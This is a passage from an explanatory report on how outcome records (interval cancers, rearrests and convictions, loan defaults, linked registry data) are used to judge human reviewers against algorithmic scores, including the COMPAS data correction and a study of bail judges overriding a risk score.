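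The three radiologists in Moshina's review had all worked on the trial whose mammograms they were judging. They may have been lenient towards their own department or, aware of that risk, unusually hard on it.

Lång and colleagues suggest that software might be used to classify these cases, since it has no hindsight. In their data, its median score rose from 6.7 out of 10 for true negatives to 9.0 for minimal signs and 9.7 for false negatives, broadly matching the panel's classifications. The software could be used to select cases for a panel to review first. But it did not reliably separate minimal signs from false negatives, the distinction on which blame depends, and it could hardly be used to settle a dispute about its own marks.

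### The cost of acting on every mark

Reviews of interval cancers leave out women whose mammograms the software marked but who had no cancer. The Norwegian study *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* examined 120 cancer-free mammograms that two software models had both placed in their top 5% for risk. About 70% of the marks were on calcifications, small specks of calcium that are mostly harmless. None was on a spiculated mass (a lump with spikes radiating from it), the most common sign in the cancers that screening had found.

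Two radiologists then judged the 120 mammograms. They rated 56 of 60 as normal when they could compare them with the woman's earlier images, but only 35 of the other 60 when they could not. A speck that has looked the same for years is no reason for concern, and neither model showed that comparison. The radiologists knew that all these women were healthy, which may have made them generous, the opposite of the bias that comes from knowing a woman had cancer. This applied equally to both halves, so it does not explain the gap between 56 and 35.

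By the same study's estimate, slightly less than 90% of mammograms in the top 5% show no cancer. For every 10,000 women screened, Lång and colleagues' Swedish region would ordinarily recall about 300 and see about 20 interval cancers. Recalling everyone with the top score would mean 1,000 recalls, at least 700 more than now, and would find at most about 4 of those 20 cancers earlier. That is about 175 additional recalls for each cancer found earlier, and Lång and colleagues explicitly advise against recalling all these women.

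A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more cancers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers* reports a test of software at two settings. At 89% specificity, the software flagged 35.2% of interval cancers and produced 109 false heatmaps, which are coloured patches that mark an area as suspicious. At 96% specificity, it flagged 23.5% and produced 48 false heatmaps. The researchers were concerned that radiologists who see too many false heatmaps stop paying attention to them.

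If a radiologist dismissed a mark on what proved to be a cancer, but also dismissed hundreds of similar marks on healthy women that year, her rule for dismissing marks may have been a good one. A panel that sees only her interval cancers cannot tell. A fairer review would mix dismissed marks from women who stayed healthy with those from women later diagnosed with cancer, and hide the outcomes until the panel had decided which marks deserved a recall. PRAIM's 1,156 dismissed alerts could be used for such a review once the German registries have supplied the interval cancer data.

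## Reoffending records after release decisions

No test shows whether a released person has committed a crime, so researchers have to choose a recorded event to stand for reoffending. Their choice can decide whether a judge's release counts as a mistake. Suppose a judge releases a man before trial. He misses a hearing, and the police later arrest him for shoplifting, but the prosecutor drops the charge. A researcher who counts missed court dates or arrests will say that the release failed, while one who counts convictions will say that it went well.

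| Event counted | Who records it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | Court | Includes people who forgot or had no transport |
| Arrest | Police | Includes innocent people, and depends on where the police patrol |
| Charge | Prosecutor or court clerk | Leaves out cases that prosecutors decline to pursue |
| Conviction | Court | Comes late, and leaves out offences nobody could prove |
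| Return to prison | Prison service | Includes broken release rules, and leaves out offences punished with a fine |

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) counts a missed court date or a new arrest before the case closes as a failure, so the man in the example fails in March. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) counts new offences that led to a jail booking, but not traffic tickets or arrests for missing court, so he fails in April. He would not fail at all in England and Wales, where the Ministry of Justice's *Guide to proven reoffending statistics* (2026) counts only offences that end in a conviction or a caution (a formal police warning). It also leaves out breaches of court orders, and it covers benefit fraud poorly because the police do not prosecute it.

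Reoffending rates differ widely depending on which event is counted. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS, 2021) followed people released from prison in 24 states in 2008. Within ten years, 82% had been arrested and 61% had returned to prison, either with a new sentence or for violating parole or probation. The source of the records also matters, since 16% had an arrest outside the state that released them, which that state's own files might not show.

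### Arrests also measure policing

An arrest happens only if somebody notices the offence and the police find a suspect. In the year to December 2025, police in England and Wales recorded 5.2 million offences, while the national survey of crime victims, which covers a somewhat different set of crimes, estimated 9.6 million. An older survey of offenders shows a wider gap. The *Guide to proven reoffending statistics* reports that this survey implied about 3.8 million people had broken the law in the previous 12 months, whereas the official reoffending figures for 2005/06 were based on about 629,000 known offenders.

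Undercounting distorts comparisons mainly when it differs between people. Suppose two men each commit three thefts in a year. Police solve a fifth of thefts in the first man's district and a tenth in the second's. The chance of at least one arrest is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, for the first man and 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, for the second. A judge who releases such men only from the first district will seem to make mistakes nearly twice as often as a colleague who releases them only from the second, although both groups behave the same way.

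An algorithm trained on arrests will give a man in a heavily policed district a higher score than a man who behaves the same way elsewhere, and checking the score against later arrests will seem to confirm it. Using convictions instead removes some wrongful arrests but leaves most of this problem, because a conviction usually starts with an arrest. Missed court dates do not depend on patrols, so they are a useful cross-check, though they do not measure crime.

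### When the clock stops

Pretrial follow-up ends when the case closes, so its length differs from person to person. If a defendant has a 2% chance of failing each month, the total risk of failure is 4% in a case that closes after two months and 22% in one that takes a year. A judge in a slow court will therefore have more recorded failures than an equally careful judge in a fast one.

Follow-up after prison has no natural end, so the reoffending rate depends on the period researchers choose. *Exploratory Analysis of Proven Reoffending Rates by Follow-Up Period*, also from the Ministry of Justice, followed offenders from 2016/17 for seven years. The group includes people leaving prison and people who received only a caution or fine.

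| Window | 3 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 14.0% | 29.4% | 38.6% | 43.7% | 49.6% | 53.2% |

A one-year follow-up identifies 55% of the people who will reoffend within seven years. Frequent offenders are overrepresented among them because someone who offends every month is very likely to reoffend within the year. The length of follow-up can also reverse a comparison between groups. Among adults whose original offence was robbery, 9.9% reoffended within three months, against 13.7% of all adults. After one year the robbery group's rate was slightly higher, at 30.7% against 28.6%, and after seven years it was 72.6% against 52.0%. An official who mostly released people convicted of robbery would look better than average after three months and much worse after seven years.

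Longer follow-up windows delay results. Even with a one-year window, the ministry did not publish its *Proven Reoffending Statistics Quarterly Bulletin, July to September 2024* (2026) until 30 July 2026. The bulletin covers people who entered the statistics in those months.

Evaluators also have to subtract time spent back in custody, because someone in a cell has little opportunity to offend. Suppose two judges each release 100 people, and an evaluator counts new arrests for a year. One judge's defendants stay free throughout and have 30 arrests. Forty of the other judge's defendants spend six months in jail for breaking release conditions, and her group has 24 arrests. She seems to have chosen better. But her defendants were free for a total of 80 years rather than 100, and 24 arrests in 80 years is the same rate as 30 in 100. (This ignores any time in jail after the arrests themselves,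 and it assumes that the jailed people were no riskier than the rest, which is often doubtful.)

Studies differ in whether they adjust for time in custody. In one analysis, Larson and colleagues excluded people from the count while they were in custody. Their defendants were free for an average of 623 days, well short of two years. The ministry's seven-year analysis does not adjust for prison, death or emigration, so some of the flattening in its later years may come from people who could no longer reoffend.

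### The COMPAS data error

COMPAS is a commercial risk score from 1 to 10 that its developer, Northpointe, calculates from a questionnaire and criminal records. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 people whom officials had scored before trial. Its reporters matched the scores to court records up to 1 April 2016 and looked for new offences within two years. They treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

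Larson and colleagues found that among people who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a higher score. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants and 28% of black defendants had received a low score. Northpointe defended COMPAS with another measure, the share of people with a given rating who went on to reoffend. The dispute helped start a field of research on fairness in algorithms, and ProPublica's published data became one of its standard test datasets.

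*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an error in the two-year reoffending file that ProPublica had published three years earlier. The court records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have been followed for two years. The file still included 998 such people, all of whom had reoffended. ProPublica had kept anyone who was followed for two years or who reoffended within two years, a mistake that Kaplan and Meier had warned about using the example of vacuum tubes. Someone scored in November 2014 and arrested the following March stayed in the file, while someone scored on the same day and never arrested was dropped.

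Barenstein removed everyone scored after the cutoff. His counts, with "high" meaning a score of 5 or more, are below.

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Did not reoffend, scored low | 2,681 | 2,681 |
| Did not reoffend, scored high | 1,282 | 1,282 |
| Reoffended, scored low | 1,216 | 841 |
| Reoffended, scored high | 2,035 | 1,412 |
| **Reoffending rate** | 45.1% | 36.2% |
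| False positive rate (scored high, among people who did not reoffend) | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate (scored low, among people who reoffended) | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Positive predictive value (reoffended, among people scored high) | 61% | 52% |
| Negative predictive value (did not reoffend, among people scored low) | 69% | 76% |

The false positive rate cannot change, because it uses only people who did not reoffend, and the correction removed none of them. The false negative rate uses only reoffenders. It stayed put because the 998 extra reoffenders had much the same scores as the others, with 62% of them scored high against 63%. The predictive values mix the two groups, so they depend on how common reoffending is:

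PPV = *p*(1 − FNR) / [*p*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*)FPR]

PPV is the positive predictive value, *p* is the reoffending rate, and FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. The formula gives a PPV of 61% when *p* is 45.1% and 52% when *p* is 36.2%. In the uncorrected file, about six in ten of the high-scoring people a judge released would seem to have reoffended, when the real figure was just over half.

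ProPublica's main finding held after the correction, as the false positive rate was still 44.8% for black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. Northpointe had based its argument on the positive predictive value, which fell from 63% to 55% for black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. The gap between the groups on that measure grew from about four points to about six.

The corrected rate may still be a little high. ProPublica did not count time in jail towards the two years, so it dropped people who were scored shortly before the cutoff, spent months in custody and did not reoffend, but kept similar people who did. Barenstein reports that an earlier cutoff, which would avoid this problem, gives much the same results.

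Many researchers had used the file as it was. Among Barenstein's examples, Northpointe missed the error in its reply to ProPublica, and two criminologists and a court official missed it in a rejoinder. A team led by Cynthia Rudin had rebuilt the data from ProPublica's original database in 2018 and may have avoided the error, but did not point it out. Barenstein's paper did not replace the file that ProPublica had put online, so anyone who downloads the original has to apply the correction themselves. A later paper that reports 7,214 defendants and a two-year reoffending rate of 45% uses the uncorrected data. So does one based on the smaller version that ProPublica used for some of its charts, in which 2,809 of 6,172 defendants (45.5%) had reoffended. The error has little effect on comparisons of false positive and false negative rates, but a model trained on the file to estimate each person's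 chance of reoffending would put that chance about nine percentage points too high on average.

### Judges who override a risk score

Researchers can test the score with Broward County's records, but the records don't show whether judges improved on it. Angelova and colleagues studied that question in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, using 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges between October 2016 and March 2020. A locally built algorithm rated each defendant's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and recommended detaining anyone with a 6 for new arrest. Judges released 54% of the people the algorithm recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

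A lenient judge will release more people who fail, however good her judgement. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they asked how many would have failed if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores.

Some of those low-scoring people were in jail and so had no outcome to measure, a problem known as selective labels. To address this, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, and some judges released nearly everybody. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the failure rate, meaning the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested. They then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%.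 For all defendants the line ended at 14.7%, the estimated failure rate if the judges released everyone. They repeated this for groups below each score cutoff to estimate the algorithm's failure rate at any release rate.

Angelova and colleagues found that judges did worse than the algorithm on average. The judges' overrides raised the failure rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than releasing the same number of people at random. The 90% estimate is the same in the original working paper, which was not peer reviewed, and in the version accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies*.

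The comparison with a lottery is the less certain of these results. Released people failed 15.9% of the time, compared with an estimated 14.7% for all defendants. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these rates imply that the people they detained were safer than those they released, and would have failed only about 9% of the time. That is possible, but the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, and an estimate 1.2 points higher would erase the difference. The 69% is therefore uncertain too, with a standard error of 14 points, compared with 6 for the 90%.

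Without the extended line, or any other assumption about the detained defendants, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more cautious version extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumes that all the remaining defendants would have failed, the assumption least favourable to the algorithm. Under this version, an estimated 87% of judges still do worse than the algorithm. Little was left to guess because several judges released almost everyone with a low score. In a court where every judge detains a third of defendants, the line would have to extend much further.

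The choice of outcome seems to matter less here, because results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crime. The result for missed court dates is reassuring because uneven policing cannot have produced it.

In the Dane County trial, by contrast, following the algorithm alone would generally have been worse than leaving the judge to decide. Both findings can be true because an algorithm can rank people well and still have a cutoff that is too strict. The Dane County analysis used the algorithm's recommendations unchanged, and they called for cash bail more often than the judge did. Angelova and colleagues moved the algorithm's cutoff until it released as many people as the judge, so only its ranking of defendants counted.

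About 10% of the judges outperformed the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their advantage probably came from information the algorithm lacked, such as signs of mental illness or drug problems. They also reacted less to recent cases. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in failure rates. The differences between judges persisted, with a correlation of 0.64, after allowing for chance, between a judge's performance in the first and second halves of her cases. Even so, the estimates were generally too imprecise to rate individual judges.

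A later study by the same researchers, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), fits less well. Judges facing re-election followed the recommendation to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. If the algorithm ranks people better than judges do, misconduct should have fallen, but it barely changed. The effect may have been too small to detect over a few weeks, or the judges may have been detaining people they had previously been right to release.

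Parole raises a different difficulty because the reviewer's decision can change the outcome while the person is free. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, found that parolees reoffended less when officers moved them to a higher supervision level than a risk score suggested. The officers may have spotted risks that the score missed. But closer supervision might have reduced offending even among parolees whom the score had rated correctly, in which case the result would be weak evidence of the officers' judgement. The measure matters again here, since an officer who sees a parolee every week will also notice more broken rules, and a count of returns to prison could make the same override look like a failure.

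## Repayment records after lending decisions

A lender's own computers log every instalment and the day it arrived, so the outcome does not depend on a police or parole officer noticing it. But someone still has to decide how late a payment must be before the loan counts as a failure, and how long to wait before counting it as a success. According to *The Credit Scoring Problem*, a textbook chapter, the definition of default alone can change the default rate on the same loans by a factor of two to four, and a loan officer's record changes with it.

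### What counts as a default

Lenders usually classify a loan as bad if it defaulted, good if it did not default at any point in the follow-up window, and indeterminate if its record is too poor to call good but not poor enough to call bad.

The usual test for default is days past due. Under the Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, a borrower defaults when a sizeable debt is more than 90 days past due. Someone who misses the instalment due on 1 March and pays nothing afterwards is in default at the end of May. In the European Union, a consumer's arrears count only if they exceed both €100 and 1% of the debt.

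The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on the application of the definition of default under Article 178* (2017) set out how banks should count the days a payment is overdue. The count stops while a law allows the borrower to suspend payments, and it may stop while a court is hearing a dispute over the debt. A bank can cancel a default caused by its own computer error, but it cannot cancel one on the ground that its loan officer should have refused the loan, because the guidelines exclude wrong credit decisions from this exception.

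The Basel rules also require a bank to record a default when it concludes that the borrower probably won't repay in full, even if no payment is late. Banks call this trigger unlikeliness to pay. Signs include selling the loan at a significant loss or easing the terms for a borrower in difficulty. Under the EBA's *Final Report on Guidelines amending the application of the definition of default* (2026), easier terms count as a default if they cost the bank more than 1% of the value of the remaining payments. A year without interest on a 4% loan costs the bank about 4%, so it counts as a default.

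This trigger is less reliable for an evaluator than a missed payment because it depends on the judgement of the bank's own staff. If the officer who approved a loan also decides whether the borrower is in difficulty, she has a reason to put off that decision.

A bank must also decide whether a default applies to one loan or to all of a customer's loans. EU rules allow banks to define default loan by loan in consumer lending, so a customer who stops paying a credit card can still have a mortgage in good standing. For most business lending, a default on one debt puts all the borrower's debts in default. An officer who approved a small firm's van loan could then be judged to have made an error because the firm fell behind on an overdraft she never saw.

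### Loans that are neither good nor bad

Indeterminate loans are typically those that reached 30 to 59 days past due and went no further, that the borrower closed early, or that the lender sold to another company. *The Credit Scoring Problem* describes dropping them as the usual practice when building a scoring model, although this biases the model's estimates.

Dropping indeterminate loans can also hide differences between reviewers. Suppose two officers each approve 1,000 loans, and 40 of each officer's loans default within a year. The first officer has 40 indeterminate loans and the second has 160. Without the indeterminate loans, their default rates are 40/960, or 4.2%, and 40/840, or 4.8%. If a quarter of the indeterminate loans default later, the totals become 50 and 80, or 5% and 8% of all loans. The second officer approved many more risky borrowers, but dropping the indeterminate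 loans shrinks the gap in default rates from 3 percentage points to 0.6.

A lender that knows how such loans usually turn out can avoid this by counting each one as a quarter of a default from the start. It can also treat them as censored and use the survival methods described earlier. Censoring is reasonable for a loan that the lender sold while the borrower was paying on time. For a borrower who is 45 days behind, censoring means assuming that he is no more likely to default than someone who has always paid, which is almost certainly wrong.

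### Choosing the window

Lenders call the follow-up period the performance window. To choose its length, they plot the share of loans that have defaulted against loan age and look for the age at which the curve flattens, after which few new defaults appear. The window is usually 12 months for unsecured consumer credit and 24 to 36 months for mortgages.

In *Assessment of Survival Analysis Approaches to IFRS9 Implementation for Retail Portfolios*, Lunelli, Bousoulas and colleagues describe a portfolio of over a million credit cards at Advanzia, a bank in Luxembourg. In most groups of customers, the monthly risk of default was near zero until the first month in which a default was possible, jumped in that month, and then fell to a lower level. If a lender stopped checking repayment records just before this jump, almost none of its decisions would look bad.

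A flat default curve doesn't prove that the remaining loans are safe, since lenders often have few old loans on file. In a curve that Botha and Verster drew for residential mortgages, the confidence interval widens with age as the number of loans shrinks, and they suggest finding the age beyond which too few remain. A curve from prosperous years may also flatten early because few borrowers lost their jobs.

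Longer windows make the evidence older. With a 12-month window, *The Credit Scoring Problem* recommends using loans granted at least 18 months ago.

In a study published in 2013, researchers used seven years of data from the Irish market to test how the lengths of the payment history and the outcome window affect behavioural scoring, in which a lender predicts default from an existing customer's recent payments. Default was easier to predict from twelve months of payment history than from longer or shorter histories. The accuracy of their logistic regression model fell significantly when they extended the outcome window beyond six months.

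Defaults in the next few months are easier to predict partly because many of the customers who default that soon have already started to miss payments. A loan officer deciding on a new applicant usually has no such warning in her own bank's files, so the greater accuracy doesn't make six months the best window for judging a decision. A lender that shortened its window to six months would report better accuracy only because it no longer counted the defaults that are hardest to foresee, and it would still lose money on those loans.

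The Irish result suggests that late defaults depend more on events after the decision. Lunelli and colleagues similarly expect a customer's application score to matter most in the first months and then become outdated. A default in month 4 is therefore better evidence against the officer than one in month 20. A lender might reasonably measure its losses over a long window and compare officers over a shorter one, provided it checks whether some officers' loans tend to fail later.

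The Irish researchers also compared two ways of applying the same window. A borrower who is 90 days late in month 4 and has caught up by month 12 is classed as bad if the lender counts defaults at any time in the window, but good if it counts only the final month. Counting defaults at any time made prediction easier. It also seems a fairer test of the algorithm, whose inputs can't include how hard the lender's collection staff will later work to get a borrower to catch up.

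### A vintage table

Lenders compare loans of the same age by grouping them into vintages, each made up of all loans granted in the same month or quarter. Suppose a lender grants loans on the first day of each of three quarters and records how many have defaulted at each age.

| Vintage | Loans | By 6 months | By 12 months | By 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | 1,000 | 5 (0.5%) | 30 (3.0%) | 50 (5.0%) |
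| Third quarter of 2024 | 1,000 | 6 (0.6%) | 36 (3.6%) | 60 (6.0%) |
| First quarter of 2025 | 8,000 | 60 (0.75%) | 360 (4.5%) | 600 (7.5%) |

Every column gets worse from top to bottom, but the lender's overall default rate at first improves. On 1 January 2025, just before the third round of lending, 36 of its 2,000 loans had defaulted, or 1.8%. Six months later, 146 of 10,000 had defaulted, or 1.5%. The rate fell because eight in ten loans were only six months old and had hardly had time to default. A manager who saw only the overall rate might have credited the officers with careful lending.

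The lender then approved no loans for a year. If no loan defaults after 18 months, 710 of the 10,000 had defaulted by 1 July 2026, or 7.1%, almost five times the rate a year earlier.

The vintage table gives an earlier but weak warning. In the 6-month column, the first two vintages differ by one default, which could easily be chance. By 18 months, the first and third vintages differ by 2.5 percentage points, more than chance would usually produce. An evaluator who waits for the 18-month column lets the lender make poor loans for another year.

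### Loan age, vintage and calendar time

A vintage may perform worse than an earlier one because the lending decisions were worse or because the economy was. In the table, the first vintage had 5, 25 and 20 new defaults in its three half-years, and the second had 6, 30 and 24, or 20% more each time. The officers may have approved loans that were 20% riskier, or the loans may have been equally risky while economic conditions raised the risk of default by 20% from each half-year to the next. Because the second vintage reached each age half a year later, both explanations predict the same counts.

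The problem is general. Analysts often model the logarithm of the default rate as a sum of three effects:

log(default rate) = A(age) + V(vintage) + C(calendar time)

Calendar time is a loan's vintage (the date it was made) plus its age. If an analyst adds *k* × age to the age effect A and *k* × vintage to the vintage effect V, and subtracts *k* × calendar time from the calendar effect C, the total for every loan stays the same. The model therefore fits equally well for any value of *k*, and the analyst cannot tell, however much data there is, how much of a steady trend is due to the lending decisions. Sudden changes are easier to assign because they affect loans of every age at once.

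Lee and Lee (2025), in *A Behavioral Scorecard Model Using Survival Analysis*, for example, followed American 30-year fixed-rate home loans for up to 36 months and counted a loan as bad once it was at least 60 days past due. The loans came from Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from lenders. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts.

| Year granted | Loans | Bad | Share bad | Average months on record |
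|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 357,132 | 18,271 | 5.1% | 26 |
| 2019 | 403,324 | 22,961 | 5.7% | 25 |
| 2020 | 501,132 | 13,673 | 2.7% | 32 |
| 2021 | 613,717 | 15,987 | 2.6% | 34 |

Loans from 2018 and 2019 went bad about twice as often as later ones, but that may not mean lenders became more careful. A third of all the bad loans went bad in just two of the 80 months, May and June 2020. The monthly rate rose from 0.05% in March 2020 to 2.0% in May, which Lee and Lee attribute to the pandemic. The spike affected loans from 2018 and 2019 at the same time, although they were of very different ages, and loans from 2021 did not yet exist. Some borrowers may have had permission to pause their payments, which under the current EU rules would have stopped the count of days past due.

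Analysts have to add an assumption to separate the three effects. Lee and Lee replaced calendar time with economic measures such as the unemployment rate, which works if these capture everything about the economy that matters to borrowers. When they tested their model on loans granted in July 2021, it predicted too few defaults in 2022 and 2023. They suggest that the economy had changed in ways the older data did not reflect, but the records would look much the same if lenders had made riskier loans that July.

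An evaluator judging reviewers can avoid most of this by comparing decisions made in the same month. Two officers' loans from July 2021 are always the same age and went through the same economic conditions. The comparison does not show whether the whole lender has become careless, but it ranks the officers fairly if they received similar applications.

### Loans repaid early

Mortgages often end long before their term because people sell the house or refinance, replacing the loan with a cheaper one. The last column of the table above shows that loans from 2019 stayed in the records for an average of 25 months. Fewer than 6% went bad, so most of those that left early must have been paid off. *Discrete-Time Survival Modelling with Dynamic Industrial Graphs for Mortgage Credit Risk* (2026) followed 91,563 Freddie Mac loans from 2007 and 2008 until December 2020. The average loan contributed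 only 45 months of data, and 6,640 loans (7.3%) reached 90 days past due.

Early repayment is a competing event, but Lee and Lee treated it as censoring. Their estimate is therefore sound only if borrowers who repaid early were like those who didn't. They probably weren't, because a borrower who refinances has to convince a new lender that he is creditworthy. The shares in the table avoid this problem because they count every loan granted.

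da Silva and Alvares (2026), in *The C-index illusion*, measured the difference on 6,457 loans from Bondora, a platform on which individuals lend to each other. The estimated share of loans defaulting within 12 months was 22.2% if they treated early repayment as censoring and 20.0% if they treated it as a competing event. The gap was only 0.2 percentage points for the platform's safest rating but 3.9 points for its riskiest. Treating early repayment as censoring therefore exaggerates the contrast between safe and risky ratings, and an officer who specialises in risky customers would look worse than she is.

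Neither figure shows whether the approvals were profitable, because a borrower who repays after eight months pays little interest. An officer whose customers all repay early could have a very low default rate and still earn the lender almost nothing.

### Judging the overrides

An officer overrides the algorithm by approving an applicant who scores below the cut-off or refusing one who scores above it. Suppose a lender's officers decide on 10,000 applications, and the lender follows the approved loans for 12 months.

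| Algorithm | Officer | Applications | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 7,600 | 228 (3%) |
| Approve | Refuse | 400 | Unknown |
| Refuse | Approve | 150 | 12 (8%) |
| Refuse | Refuse | 1,850 | Unknown |

Officers approved 150 applicants below the cut-off, and 12 of them (8%) defaulted. If the algorithm had predicted a default rate of 12% for this group, the officers chose well. They also did well on a plain count of errors, because they prevented 138 needless refusals and introduced 12 defaults. But if the lender breaks even at a default rate of 6%, one default costs as much as about 16 repaid loans earn. The 12 defaults then cost the earnings of about 188 loans, and only 138 were repaid. The lender would lose money on these approvals even if the officers knew more about the applicants than the algorithm did.

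With 12 defaults among 150 loans, the 95% confidence interval for the default rate runs from about 5% to 13%. That range includes both the break-even rate and the algorithm's prediction, so chance could account for the observed rate's difference from either one.

The lender has no repayment records for the 400 applicants who were refused despite scoring above the cut-off. If the algorithm predicted a default rate of 4% for this group, or 16 defaults, the refusals saved the lender money only if more than 24 of the applicants would have defaulted. Approving a random 100 of the 400 would not settle this quickly, because the lender would have to distinguish about 4 defaults from 6. A credit bureau, which collects repayment records from many lenders, may show whether some of the refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. Those loans may have had a different size or interest rate, and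 the bureau has no repayment record for applicants whom every lender refused.

Some outcomes are also missing when an evaluator compares two ratings of loans that a lender has already granted. Da Silva and Alvares re-ran a model that Bone-Winkel and Reichenbach had built in 2024 to re-rate Bondora's loans. By the end of the loan term, an estimated 12.6% of the model's highest-rated loans had defaulted, compared with 17.1% of the platform's. When they counted only completed loans, the figures were 14.9% and 20.2%. On either calculation, the model's highest-rated loans seem safer than the platform's, but the comparison includes only loans that somebody had funded.

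To judge overrides, a lender must keep each applicant's score and the cut-off that applied on the day of the decision. Approving someone with a score of 610 is an override if the cut-off was 620 that month, but not if it was 600. The lender must also record any change to the loan terms. If an officer approves a low-scoring applicant for half the amount he asked for, his repayment does not prove that the algorithm was wrong about the full loan.

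The car-loan trial had no such overrides, so the closest evidence is the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, in which judges' overrides raised the failure rate. Their method would be harder to use in lending. A lender could assign applications to officers at random, as the court did with its cases, but it is less likely to employ officers who approve nearly everyone. It would therefore have to guess much more about the applicants whom all its officers refuse.

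## Errors and obstacles in linking records

A screening programme has to match its women to records in another organisation's registry, often using only a name, date of birth and address, whereas a lender's repayment records carry the loan number. A missed match leaves two records of the same person unconnected, and a false match joins the records of two different people.

### Matching by rule

Deterministic linkage follows a fixed rule, for example that two records belong together if the surname, first name and date of birth all agree, so a single typing error in any of these breaks the match. In *Probabilistic record linkage* (2015), Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues matched two small files that listed the same four people by first and last name. Deterministic linkage found only one of them, because the files differed in capital letters, hyphens and nicknames, and spelt one surname both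 "Steele" and "Steel".

Matching works almost perfectly when both databases hold the same personal number. *Impact of linkage level on inferences from big data analyses* compares two ways of matching 916,854 patients in South Korea's cancer registry to insurance claims. Matching by name, sex and date of birth missed 28.7% of the patients and matched 0.2% falsely. Matching by resident registration number missed 0.3%.

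### Matching by weight

Where no such number exists, national statistics offices mostly use a method that Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969, according to *On linkage bias-correction for estimators using iterated bootstraps* (2025). Instead of demanding that every field agree, it adds up the evidence from each. Two probabilities describe a field:

- *m* is the probability that the field agrees when the two records belong to the same person. Typing errors, marriages and house moves keep it below 1.
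- *u* is the probability that the field agrees by coincidence when the records belong to different people.

A field that agrees adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the pair's score, and a field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to free linkage software from the UK Ministry of Justice, also adds a starting weight that reflects how rarely two records match. If the total is *M*, the probability that the records belong to the same person is 2ᴹ/(1 + 2ᴹ).

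Suppose a programme screened 50,000 women, and the registry's extract lists 500 breast cancers, 350 of them in these women. Comparing every woman with every cancer produces 25 million pairs, of which 350 are true matches. The starting weight is therefore log₂(350/25,000,000), or about −16.1. Suppose also that the woman in the fictional case married between her mammogram and her diagnosis, so her surname differs between the two files. The values of *m* and *u* below are invented.

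| Field | *m* | *u* | Agrees? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | | | | −16.12 |
| First name | 0.95 | 0.01 | Yes | +6.57 |
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.005 | No | −4.31 |
| Date of birth | 0.98 | 0.0001 | Yes | +13.26 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.001 | Yes | +9.64 |
| **Total** | | | | **9.04** |

A total of 9.04 means a 99.8% probability of a match. If she had moved house as well, the postcode would contribute −2.32 instead of +9.64, and the probability would fall to 12%. The programme would then probably reject the pair, and its files would show that the radiologist had been right to clear her.

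Fellegi and Sunter's rule has two thresholds. The software links pairs that score above the upper one and rejects pairs below the lower one, and a clerk examines those in between. For any two error rates the user will accept, this rule leaves the clerk the fewest pairs to check.

Adding the weights assumes that the fields are independent, which is often untrue within families. Suppose the woman has a twin sister at the same address who also develops breast cancer. The sister's registry record agrees with the woman's screening record on surname, date of birth and postcode, so it scores 10.0, more than the woman's own record after her marriage. Personal numbers do not fully prevent this error. *Assessing data linkage quality in cohort studies* (Harron, Doidge and Goldstein, 2020) mentions system errors that gave both twins the same number.

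Raising the threshold for accepting a match reduces false matches but increases missed ones. Harron, Doidge and colleagues (2017) measured this trade-off in *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data*, using English hospital records of 72,817 babies whose mothers they could identify from another source.

| Method | Babies left unlinked | Links to the wrong mother |
|---|---|---|
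| Exact agreement on six fields | 51.5% | 0.1% |
| Weights, high threshold | 10.7% | 0.3% |
| Weights, low threshold | 0.4% | 0.9% |

German official statisticians usually try to avoid false matches, according to *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026). In screening, this preference makes radiologists look more accurate than they are, because more of the cancers they missed go unlinked.

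### What the errors do to a screening result

Suppose radiologists find 250 cancers among the 50,000 women, and another 100 are diagnosed before the next screen. Programme sensitivity is 250/350, or 71.4%. The programme's own files contain the 250, but the evaluator can find the 100 only through the registry. If the linkage misses 10% of them, the evaluator counts 90, and sensitivity appears to be 250/340, or 73.5%. This error of 2.1 points is more than half the size of the 3.6-point rise in the two-year Danish comparison, although the radiologists in this example are no more accurate.

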